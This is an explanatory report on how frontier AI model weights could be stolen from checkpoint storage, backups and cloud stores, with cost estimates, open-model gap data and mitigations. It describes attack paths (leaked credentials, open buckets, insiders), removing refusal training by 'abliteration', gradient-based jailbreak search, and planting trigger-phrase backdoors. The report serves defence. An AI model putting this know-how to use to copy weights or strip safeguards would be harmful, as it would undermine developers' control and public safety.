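# Theft of AI model weights from checkpoint storage, backups and cloud model stores

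## What are model weights, and where are copies of them kept?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them, they determine what the model produces for any input. Stealing the weights means copying the files that make up a trained model without the owner's permission. Security specialists call this exfiltration, a general term for unauthorized copying of data out of its owner's systems. Someone who has the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without having paid to train it, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

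Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A thief gains nothing by stealing these open-weight models, and RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, sees no value in guarding particular copies of them. Theft matters when developers keep the weights private, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do with their leading models.

In 2024, OpenAI described model weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*). Backup programs, cloud storage and copying tools handle weights like any other large file, and a developer never has just one copy.

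### How training produces weights

A new language model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. Training improves the weights in a very long series of small steps. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving training runs, describes each step as a loop. A forward pass runs a batch of text through the model and measures its error. A backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if each weight were changed slightly. A program called the optimizer then adjusts all the weights at once.

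The usual optimizer, Adam, does not rely on the latest gradient alone. For every weight it keeps two running averages, and *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the rule that uses them:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves by almost the full learning rate, while one whose gradient flips back and forth hardly moves. The two averages form the optimizer state. A finished model runs without it, but *LLMTailor* reports that a training job restarted without it can have large spikes in error or noisy updates.

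### Checkpoints and their size

Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, shows how copies accumulate. Its 405 billion parameters (the individual learned numbers) are publicly available, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its training in unusual detail. Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At that scale, failures happen several times a day. Over one 54-day stretch, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. Because the chips work in lockstep, a single failure can force the whole job to restart.

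To recover from failures, a training job saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in training, often with the extra data that the job needs to resume. Each of Meta's chips wrote its own portion, between 1 MB and 4 GB, to a 240-petabyte storage system spread over 7,500 servers. Meta's engineers wanted to save more often, because every failure loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

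The size of such a checkpoint depends on the number of weights and the bytes stored for each. A 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, so 405 billion of them take 810 GB. During training, the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of every weight, precise enough to register very small changes, and the two running averages at 32 bits each. Han and colleagues put the total at 14 bytes per parameter.

| Content of a resumable checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 405 billion parameters |
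|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 810 GB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Total | 14 | 5,670 GB, or about 5.7 TB |

Other published figures are consistent with this. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a checkpoint size of 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or 14 bytes per parameter. *LLMTailor* reports that a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

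The 5.7 TB figure for Llama is an estimate based on a common checkpoint layout, not a measurement, and layouts vary. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that leave out the 16-bit weights, which the software rebuilds from the master copy on loading. At 12 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model took about 2.0 TB, and a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 4.9 TB with the same layout. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports training one of Alibaba's Qwen models with a different optimizer. The checkpoint saved for resuming training was 923 GB, only about four times the 225 GB exported for serving and evaluation.

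A checkpoint usually consists of many files. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes how each chip saves the part of the model that it holds, which produces many different objects spread over those files. One stolen fragment is of little use, but a job that resumes from a checkpoint has to read all the fragments, so some identity in the system always has permission to fetch the full set. Newer formats also make the set easier to handle. Tao and colleagues label every piece with its place in the whole, so that engineers can export a checkpoint to another format without occupying a large cluster. The labels would also help a thief convert a stolen copy without one.

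### Where the copies go

Han and colleagues classify checkpoint storage by which failures it survives. A copy in the training machine's own memory is the quickest to restore, but it is lost if that machine fails. A copy in a neighbouring machine's memory survives that failure but is lost if the whole rack loses power. Only remote persistent storage survives all these failures, so full checkpoints are kept there.

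Companies store checkpoints in different systems. Meta has its own file system, and the 2024 survey reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a different one. The survey also finds that object stores have become widely adopted for checkpoints. An object store, such as Amazon S3, is a cloud service that keeps files in named containers called buckets and provides them to any requester with the right permission. The requester proves its permission with a credential, which is a password, key or token. Most requests come from programs rather than people, and these programs use service accounts, which are software identities with their own permissions.

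Engineers also save copies in other places to save time. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on training, writing a 152 GB model to slow network storage takes about 50 minutes. The *FlashNext-RL* engineers instead saved their full checkpoints to the training machine's local drive, which took about 70 seconds, and accepted that they would lose the checkpoint if the machine was replaced. Mistakes also create copies that nobody guards because nobody knows about them. *What Broke & Why* warns that a job can silently write to the wrong location when the network drive is not attached where the engineer thinks it is.

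Backups can also contain copies of the weights. A snapshot is a point-in-time copy of a disk or storage volume, usually made for backup. It captures everything on the disk, so it can preserve a checkpoint that an engineer stored there temporarily and later deleted. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways attackers get around an owner's main defences. It recommends moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems with strict access control. This measure is part of SL2, the second level on RAND's scale of protection, which runs from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (the most capable states).

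Several versions of a model can remain in storage after the main training run ends. Meta produced the pre-trained Llama 3 by averaging several checkpoints from the last phase, so it had to keep all of them. It then ran six rounds of further training on human feedback. During these rounds, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data and settings, had human raters compare several models, and sometimes generated new training data with the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill. Each variant takes up another 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the late ones were probably close in ability to the model that Meta released.

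Versions for serving are smaller. Eight 80 GB H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, too little for Llama's 16-bit weights, so Meta had to spread the weights over two machines. It also made a version that stores many of the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, a technique called quantization, and after some adjustments found a negligible effect on the model's answers. Such versions are now routine. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 56 GB in 16-bit form and 31 GB in 8-bit form, and a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters, stored partly in 4 bits, at about 160 GB. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a lossless method that shrinks Llama 3.1 405B to 551 GB with identical outputs. A thief would therefore have to move only as much data as the smallest version that still performs well, which is far less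 than the 5.7 TB checkpoint.

Serving machines commonly fetch these versions from an artifact registry, a service that stores and versions build products, including models and software containers. Copies also leave the developer's own systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to the Bedrock documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon keeps one account per model provider in every region where Bedrock operates. After a provider delivers a model, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software in those accounts, which the provider cannot access. A developer whose model runs in ten regions therefore probably has ten more sets of weights that its own security staff cannot inspect. A write-up on AWS Community shows serving machines that read from two buckets, one for the base model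 and one for a customer's fine-tuned model, which the customer has trained further on its own data. AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails* explains that each customer who tunes a model gets a private copy.

Some customers hold the weights on their own premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to a press account quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong.

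### Stored copies and running copies

A running model also holds a copy of the weights, but this copy is harder to steal. Chip memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the weights are split across many chips (sixteen for Llama at 16 bits), so an attacker needs control of those machines while they run. Confidential computing aims to make this theft harder still, using hardware that keeps data encrypted in use so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

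Checkpoints stay in storage after the training job ends, until somebody deletes them. Operators have little need to delete them to free space. Meta's 240 petabytes of storage could hold more than 40,000 checkpoints of 5.7 TB each if it held nothing else. Each new use of the files also adds to the list of those with permission to read them, which includes the training job, the evaluation team, the conversion script, the backup program and the serving fleet. A thief with the training job's credential can fetch the same files from the object store as the job can. Encrypting the stored files helps only if that credential does not also give access to the key. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as just files, which an operator must decrypt and deploy before anyone can use them, and argues that the need to keep them available online sets them apart from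 other valuable software.

For most uses, RAND suggests that the owner give people a narrow interface that returns the model's answers but never the weight file, since they do not need to read the weights to query the model. This works poorly for checkpoints, because a job that resumes training has to read every byte.

Weights can also be sent between machines over a network without a stored file. When a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, the machines that generate those attempts need updated weights. In *FlashNext-RL*, the training machine sent about 260 GB this way to 24 other chips after every step, or roughly every 22 minutes.

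### Five events that news reports call a leak

Of the five events commonly called a "leak", only the copying of weights gives someone else the weights themselves. An intruder might take them from storage, a trusted recipient might pass them on, or an employee might post them before the planned release date. The copy will still work even if the owner changes every password afterwards.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is different from theft of its weights. An attacker with a stolen credential can query the model at the owner's expense, perhaps for months, but doesn't obtain the weights and loses access when the owner cancels the credential. RAND also treats misuse of the interfaces to hosted models as a separate problem from theft.

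In distillation, an imitator sends a model a large number of questions, collects the replies and pays to train another model on them. The new model has its own weights but behaves similarly to the original, more closely on the kinds of question that the imitator asked. RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways of attacking weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. One of its countermeasures is to limit how many queries a single credential can make. Better protection of checkpoints would not prevent distillation, because no file leaves the owner's storage.

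Stolen source code can reveal how a company trains and serves its models, including their architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and far more people need to know it. A thief with only the code would still need the data and computing power to train a model. Stolen code can also expose the weights indirectly, because it sometimes contains a credential for the storage bucket that holds them.

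An attacker may also replace weights with altered ones, for instance to make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. This requires permission to write to the store, whereas copying requires only permission to read, and many systems grant the two separately. Replacing the weights does not itself disclose them, but everyone who uses the model afterwards gets the attacker's version. Serving machines can prevent this by checking the file against a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version before loading it, provided that the attacker cannot change the fingerprint too.

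## Why can a stolen copy replace a training run, and what does it lack?

A developer pays for a training run once and ends up with a set of files. Copying those files can stand in for the run itself if three things are true:

1. The weights, the architecture and the tokenizer fix the model's behaviour. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into numbered pieces, called tokens, and turns the model's output back into text.
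2. A copied file is identical to the original.
3. Running a model costs far less than training it.

According to RAND, reproducing a model's weights takes computing power, training data and the developer's improvements to the training method, while someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model.

A stolen copy behaves almost exactly like the original. For a given input, the same weights produce the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. The serving software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, so the two copies may word an answer differently, just as a single copy may when a user asks the same question twice.

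The architecture is a short specification. For Llama 3 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 126 layers, 128 attention heads and 16,384 numbers to represent each token. RAND suggests that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, since the dimensions of the stored tables match the sizes of the layers. A few settings can't be inferred this way, such as the constant of 500,000 that Llama uses to encode each token's position. These are usually stored in a small configuration file next to the weights.

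### The cost of training and of running

Engineers estimate both costs in arithmetic operations:

training ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. *LIMINAL* (2025), a paper on how fast language models can run, counts Llama's operations this way. Training includes the same forward pass, plus a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the weights and the values passed between layers. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the training formula as the standard approximation.

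Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations, which matches the figure Meta reports. Running the model takes 2 × 405 billion, or 8.1 × 10¹¹, operations per token. A thief would have to process about 47 trillion tokens, three times the training data, before running the model had taken as much computation as training it.

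Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. This makes little difference in training, where Nvidia gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for one 8,192-token sequence, about 9% more than the formula. It matters much more when the model runs on long texts. By *LIMINAL*'s method of counting, attention at Llama's full context length of 128,000 tokens adds about 1.1 × 10¹² operations per token, which more than doubles the computation needed to run the model.

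Many newer models need less computation to run than their size suggests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, and *UberWeb* counts only the active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion per token, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. It needs about an eighteenth of Llama's operations per token, although a thief would still need to hold all 235 billion weights in memory.

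The dollar cost of training depends on chip time. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That figure is plausible because Meta's chips each sustained about 400 trillion operations per second in the main phase of training, and at that speed 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations take 26 million hours. Restarts and later training could account for the rest.

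H100 rental prices vary widely. The training run would cost about $105 million at the market median of about $3.39 an hour given in Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), a page that the chip-rental marketplace Akash updated in November. It would cost $72 million at the one-year contract price of $2.35 that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives for March 2026, and $184 million at the AWS list price of $5.97 in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). These estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. They are in the same range as the training costs that RAND cites for two older models, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

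Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. The 8-bit version of Llama 3 405B is about 405 GB, so it fits on one machine with eight H100s. At the median price, eight H100s cost $27 an hour, or about $240,000 a year. They would have to run for 440 years to use as much chip time as Meta spent on training.

If those eight chips worked as fast as they did in training, they would process about 4,000 tokens per second, at roughly $2 per million tokens. RAND's 2024 estimate for running a leading model was under $5 per million. The 4,000 figure is an upper limit, because chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory when they generate text. At 20 tokens per second per user, one machine could serve at most 200 people at once.

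### How close the copy comes to the original

Open-weight models allow a lawful test of the argument, because outsiders can run exact copies of them on their own machines. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran such a test on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition, even though it ran the 8-bit version.

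Full performance required some information that the weights do not contain. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings, and its scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had published for mathematics questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in instructions, token limits and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools. Someone who steals a private model may have no published settings to follow, but a loss of 5–10% until they find a better prompt is minor compared with a training bill of $100 million.

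"Near-complete replication" therefore fairly describes what the thief gets, as long as it refers only to the model. The developer's product has other parts, and the developer's ability to build the next model depends on things that are not in the stolen files.

| What may be missing | What the thief cannot do without it | Can a competent thief replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and recommended prompts | Get full accuracy, or any sensible output if a core setting is wrong | Yes, by testing |
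| Serving software | Run the model efficiently | Yes for common architectures, with more work for unusual ones |
| Tools around the model | Let the model search, run code or complete long tasks | Mostly, with engineering effort |
| Chips for many users | Sell a large service | Only with a lot of money and a willing supplier |
| Training data | Repeat or correct the training run | Partly |
| Staff knowledge | Diagnose faults and build a successor | Slowly, through hiring and research |
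| Later updates | Keep up with the developer | Only by stealing again |

Public software provides much of what a thief needs to run a stolen model. The cloud company Vultr's guide *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* explains how to run that model on eight newer Nvidia chips with vLLM, a free serving program. If the stolen model has a secret architecture, the thief's engineers have to adapt a program like vLLM to it, unless the developer's serving software was stolen too.

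Training data and staff knowledge matter more for building the next model than for using the stolen one. RAND notes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief could collect much of it too. The developer's choices about how to use that data are harder to recover. Meta trained several small models on each candidate mix of data, used them to predict how a large model would perform, and settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The weights reflect such choices but do not list them or record the experiments that failed.

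The chip shortage limits some thieves much more than others. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out across all types of AI chip in early 2026. That would hamper a company that wanted to serve a stolen model to millions of customers, but an intelligence service or criminal group that wants the model for its own use needs only a machine or two.

### What weights allow that a hosted service does not

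A developer that hosts its own model can monitor requests, block some of them with classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous content), ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that a developer permanently loses these controls when it publishes weights. The developer loses the same controls over a stolen copy, and may not know that the theft has happened.

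Classifiers and monitoring are not part of the weights, so a stolen copy comes without them. CAISI tested versions of American models with these safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it. But AISI finds that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a technique that edits the weights to suppress the internal activity behind refusals.

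DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts, without altering the weights. On a hosted service, the provider could notice such attempts and close the account.

The thief can also train the model further for a chosen purpose. Meta added image recognition to Llama by training new layers, about 100 billion parameters for the largest model, without changing the language weights. Changing all the weights takes more hardware. The recipe in Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) requires at least 576 chips with 80 GB of memory each, while running the model takes eight. At the median H100 price, 576 chips cost about $47,000 a day, which is more than most amateurs can afford but well within the budget of a company or a state.

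Having the weights also makes the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards much more efficient. A user of a hosted model can only send prompts and study the replies, while someone with the weights can run a backward pass to calculate how each change to a prompt would shift the answer. A prompt that works on the copy will probably also work on the developer's hosted model, which has the same weights, unless a classifier catches it.

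### Checkpoints from the middle of training

A thief who reaches checkpoint storage may find an unfinished model. Meta first pre-trained Llama 3 on a huge body of text, then post-trained it to follow instructions, adding safety training only in this second stage. A checkpoint from the first stage therefore has most of the model's knowledge but no refusal training for the thief to remove.

Such a checkpoint is also less useful as it stands, because it continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Meta saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning during post-training. The thief would have to do that training, which takes suitable data, skill and more chip time. Checkpoints from late in post-training need little or no such work, but they already include most of the safety training.

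Optimizer state matters to a thief who wants to continue an interrupted run. Without it, the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, restart from zero. After the usual correction for the empty averages, m / √v is close to +1 or −1 for every weight on the first step. Each weight therefore moves by about the full learning rate in a direction set by a single batch of text, even if it should hardly move. This helps explain the spikes in error that *LLMTailor* reports.

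The standard remedy for missing optimizer state is warm-up, in which engineers start with a very small learning rate and raise it as the optimizer's averages fill. Meta did this during its image training, when it moved the same weights to a better dataset and restarted the optimizer. A thief without the optimizer state can therefore continue training, but somewhat less efficiently.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

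The main objection to the replication argument is that a stolen model ages. Its developer moves on to better versions, and other companies publish models that are just as good. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests, gives an idea of the speed. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, has a score of 150. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a score of 152, in April 2026. If someone had stolen GPT-5 on its release date, they would have had about eight months before anyone could download an equivalent. (The margins of error overlap, so the eight months are approximate.)

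A stolen copy also saves less computation when a developer can train a similar model with less. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained the previous version, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is eleven times higher, but Kimi K2.5 scored 148, two points below GPT-5.

By the summer of 2026, some observers thought the gap had closed. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web interfaces. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. If that is right, a company that wants a cheap coding assistant has little reason to buy stolen weights.

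Several groups measured the gap between open and closed models in 2026, mostly by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as a given open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a public index of general ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI and AISI ran their own tests, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers one of CAISI's earlier results. Epoch AI published a separate figure for hacking ability, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

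| Source | Time of measurement | Models and skills compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, general ability | 177 days |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
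| Digital Watch, on CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Epoch AI also finds that open models do worse on private tests, and suspects that their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months to four.

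Catching up can be uneven, as Kimi K3 was competitive at ordinary programming but well behind at hacking, a skill that makes stolen weights dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the Axios report, reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

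Open models can still do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker who needs only that level of ability can use an open model instead of stealing one.

For the most capable models, a lead of a few months still matters. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A theft would give one attacker those abilities immediately.

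All these measurements also start from the day a closed model reached the public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low because companies sometimes hold back their best models. A thief's lead over everyone who relies on open models is therefore roughly the measured gap plus the time between the theft and the model's release. If the gap is four months, stealing a model six months before release would give a lead of about ten months.

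CAISI's results include Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. It scored 57% on the browser-exploitation tasks, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

The objection that a stolen copy goes out of date is therefore strong for a model that has been on sale for half a year, but much weaker for an unreleased one. Developers store unreleased models from the first checkpoint onwards, so a thief with lasting access to that storage could take each new version as it appears and would lose little when any single copy went out of date.

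## How do attackers reach checkpoints, backups and snapshots?

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal model weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated data or networks, physical break-ins, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (recruiting or pressuring people). The researchers interviewed 32 experts and searched for real attacks of each kind. They kept a vector if they found such an attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that never became public.

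Some of the 38 vectors do not involve stored files. Distillation uses only the model's answers, and a side-channel attack picks up signals such as a machine's power use. The table shows the vectors that lead most directly to checkpoints and their copies, with RAND's estimate of how likely each type of attacker is to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The amateur is one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The criminal group has about ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million, and RAND puts insiders in the same class. The top state operation has about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

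| Path to the stored files | RAND's vector | Amateur | Criminal group or insider | Top state operation | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Exposed credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | Thefts of other data; researchers found a token that opened private models |
| Open bucket or sharing link | Incorrect configuration | 2 | 3 | 3 | Thefts of other data; researchers found 38 TB exposed at Microsoft |
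| Backup, snapshot or forgotten copy | Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 3 | 5 | Thefts of other data from backups and a laptop |
| Training cluster | Vulnerabilities in machine-learning software | 1 | 4 | 5 | Attackers reached sensitive data |
| Insider | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 5 | Thefts of other secrets; leaks of weights by trusted recipients |
| Supplier or cloud host | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 2 | 4 | Thefts of other data |

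These scores are rough averages of expert opinion about a typical technology company with only common protections, so they probably overstate the danger to a well-defended developer. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

RAND has not replaced the list since 2024. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended it to cover research ideas and training methods. Their version has 44 attack vectors, most of them from the original list, and they present it as an addition to the framework for weights. The experts they consulted rated exploiting exposed credentials and misconfigured systems as feasible even for amateurs, because these attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

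The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, before the 2026 breaches of AI companies. Because there is little evidence about weights themselves, the case for concern about most attack paths rests on thefts of other data from similar systems and on systems that researchers have found exposed.

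### Stolen and over-broad credentials

An object store's security depends on every credential staying secret, but many leak. Engineers put keys in code to make a script run, and later publish the code. Attackers also trick employees into revealing passwords or record their keystrokes. In the breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, the attacker broke into an employee's home computer through a flaw in media software, according to RAND. A fix had been available for more than two years. The attacker then recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material.

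A stolen credential that can read only one bucket of test data is of little use by itself, but attackers often use their initial access to find credentials with broader permissions. At the Sands Hotel, attackers broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior engineer's credentials and compromised the rest of the network. RAND estimates that a criminal group has more than an 80% chance of expanding its access in this way.

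AI companies often expose credentials. In late 2025 the cloud security company Wiz examined the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI start-ups, excluding the few with no presence on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wiz searched the companies' public code and its history, as well as code that employees had published under their own names. Its *Exposure Report* found verified leaks of credentials or other secrets at 65% of the companies, including one with no public code of its own.

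Wiz's most relevant finding for stored weights was a single token that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing models. The token was in a deleted copy of some code. Wiz does not name the company involved or report that anyone stole the models. Other leaked keys exposed the training data for many private models.

The 65% figure counts a company with one leaked key the same as a company with dozens, and many of the keys had nothing to do with weights. The sample covers fewer than 50 well-known companies, and Wiz sells products that detect such leaks. Still, almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply, so some of the keys may have kept working long after Wiz found them.

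GitGuardian, another company that searches for leaked credentials, found nearly 29 million of them exposed on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). Code written with AI assistants leaked credentials at twice the rate of code written by people alone. The count covers all kinds of software, so it shows how common these leaks are but not how many of the credentials give access to stored model weights.

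Short-lived credentials limit the damage from such mistakes. If a training job receives a new credential every hour, a key found in old code no longer works. The owner can also restrict each credential to one bucket, to either reading or writing, and to requests from the company's own network. Scanners that check code before publication catch many of the remaining leaks, and physical security keys make it much harder to trick an employee into giving away a login.

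### Why encryption at rest does not stop a valid request

Cloud stores usually encrypt files at rest (on disk). Typically, the store encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key held by a separate key service. When a request arrives, the store checks the credential, has the key service decrypt the data key, decrypts the file and sends the readable contents. A training job needs those contents to load its checkpoint, but a thief with the job's credential receives them too.

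Encryption at rest protects the data on stolen or discarded disks, as long as the keys are stored elsewhere. RAND describes a data centre in Chicago where robbers overpowered a guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. It also cites companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data.

Encryption can also help against remote thieves if the owner grants permission to read a file separately from permission to use its key. A backup program can then copy encrypted checkpoints without being able to decrypt them, so a thief who steals its credential can't decrypt them either. The training job needs both permissions, so separating them doesn't help if a thief steals that job's credential.

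Emergency access can undo the separation. Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may have "break glass" accounts, which give certain staff access to all the relevant encryption keys for use in emergencies or to meet legal demands. RAND is especially worried about these accounts because they bypass many other defences, and some of the departments that hold them have little technical expertise.

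### Buckets and sharing links open to outsiders

Attackers don't need stolen credentials when owners leave their data exposed. RAND cites nearly 23,000 databases that attackers held to ransom after their owners left them without a password. Someone can also expose a storage bucket by accidentally making it public or by creating a link that gives access to more of it than intended.

Microsoft's AI researchers made the second mistake. In July 2020 they published code on GitHub with a link for downloading open image-recognition models from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link gave access to the entire storage account, which Wiz discovered in June 2023. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal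 messages. Six full checkpoints of Llama 3 405B would take up less than 38 TB, but neither Wiz nor Microsoft reports any private model weights among the files.

The link was a shared access signature, a web address with a built-in signature that works for anyone who has it. Its creator chooses which files it covers, what visitors can do with them and when it expires. This one covered everything in the account and let visitors read, change or delete files. In October 2021, just after it expired, someone extended it to 2051.

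Administrators had little chance of noticing the exposure. The account's settings still showed it as private, and the cloud service had no record of the link because this type of link is signed on the creator's own computer. Wiz also points out that an attacker could have altered the models other researchers were downloading.

Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft (2023) said that the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, and that the storage service had no vulnerability. Its scanner had already detected the link, but the finding had been marked as a false alarm. Microsoft fixed the cause of that error and extended its scanning to links that grant excessive permissions or last too long.

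Microsoft advises developers to create links that cover as few files as possible, allow only the necessary actions and expire within an hour. But Wiz advises against using this type of link for outsiders at all, because the owner can cancel one only by replacing the account's key, which also cancels every other link signed with it. Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for public files. With one, even a carelessly made link would have exposed only files meant for the public.

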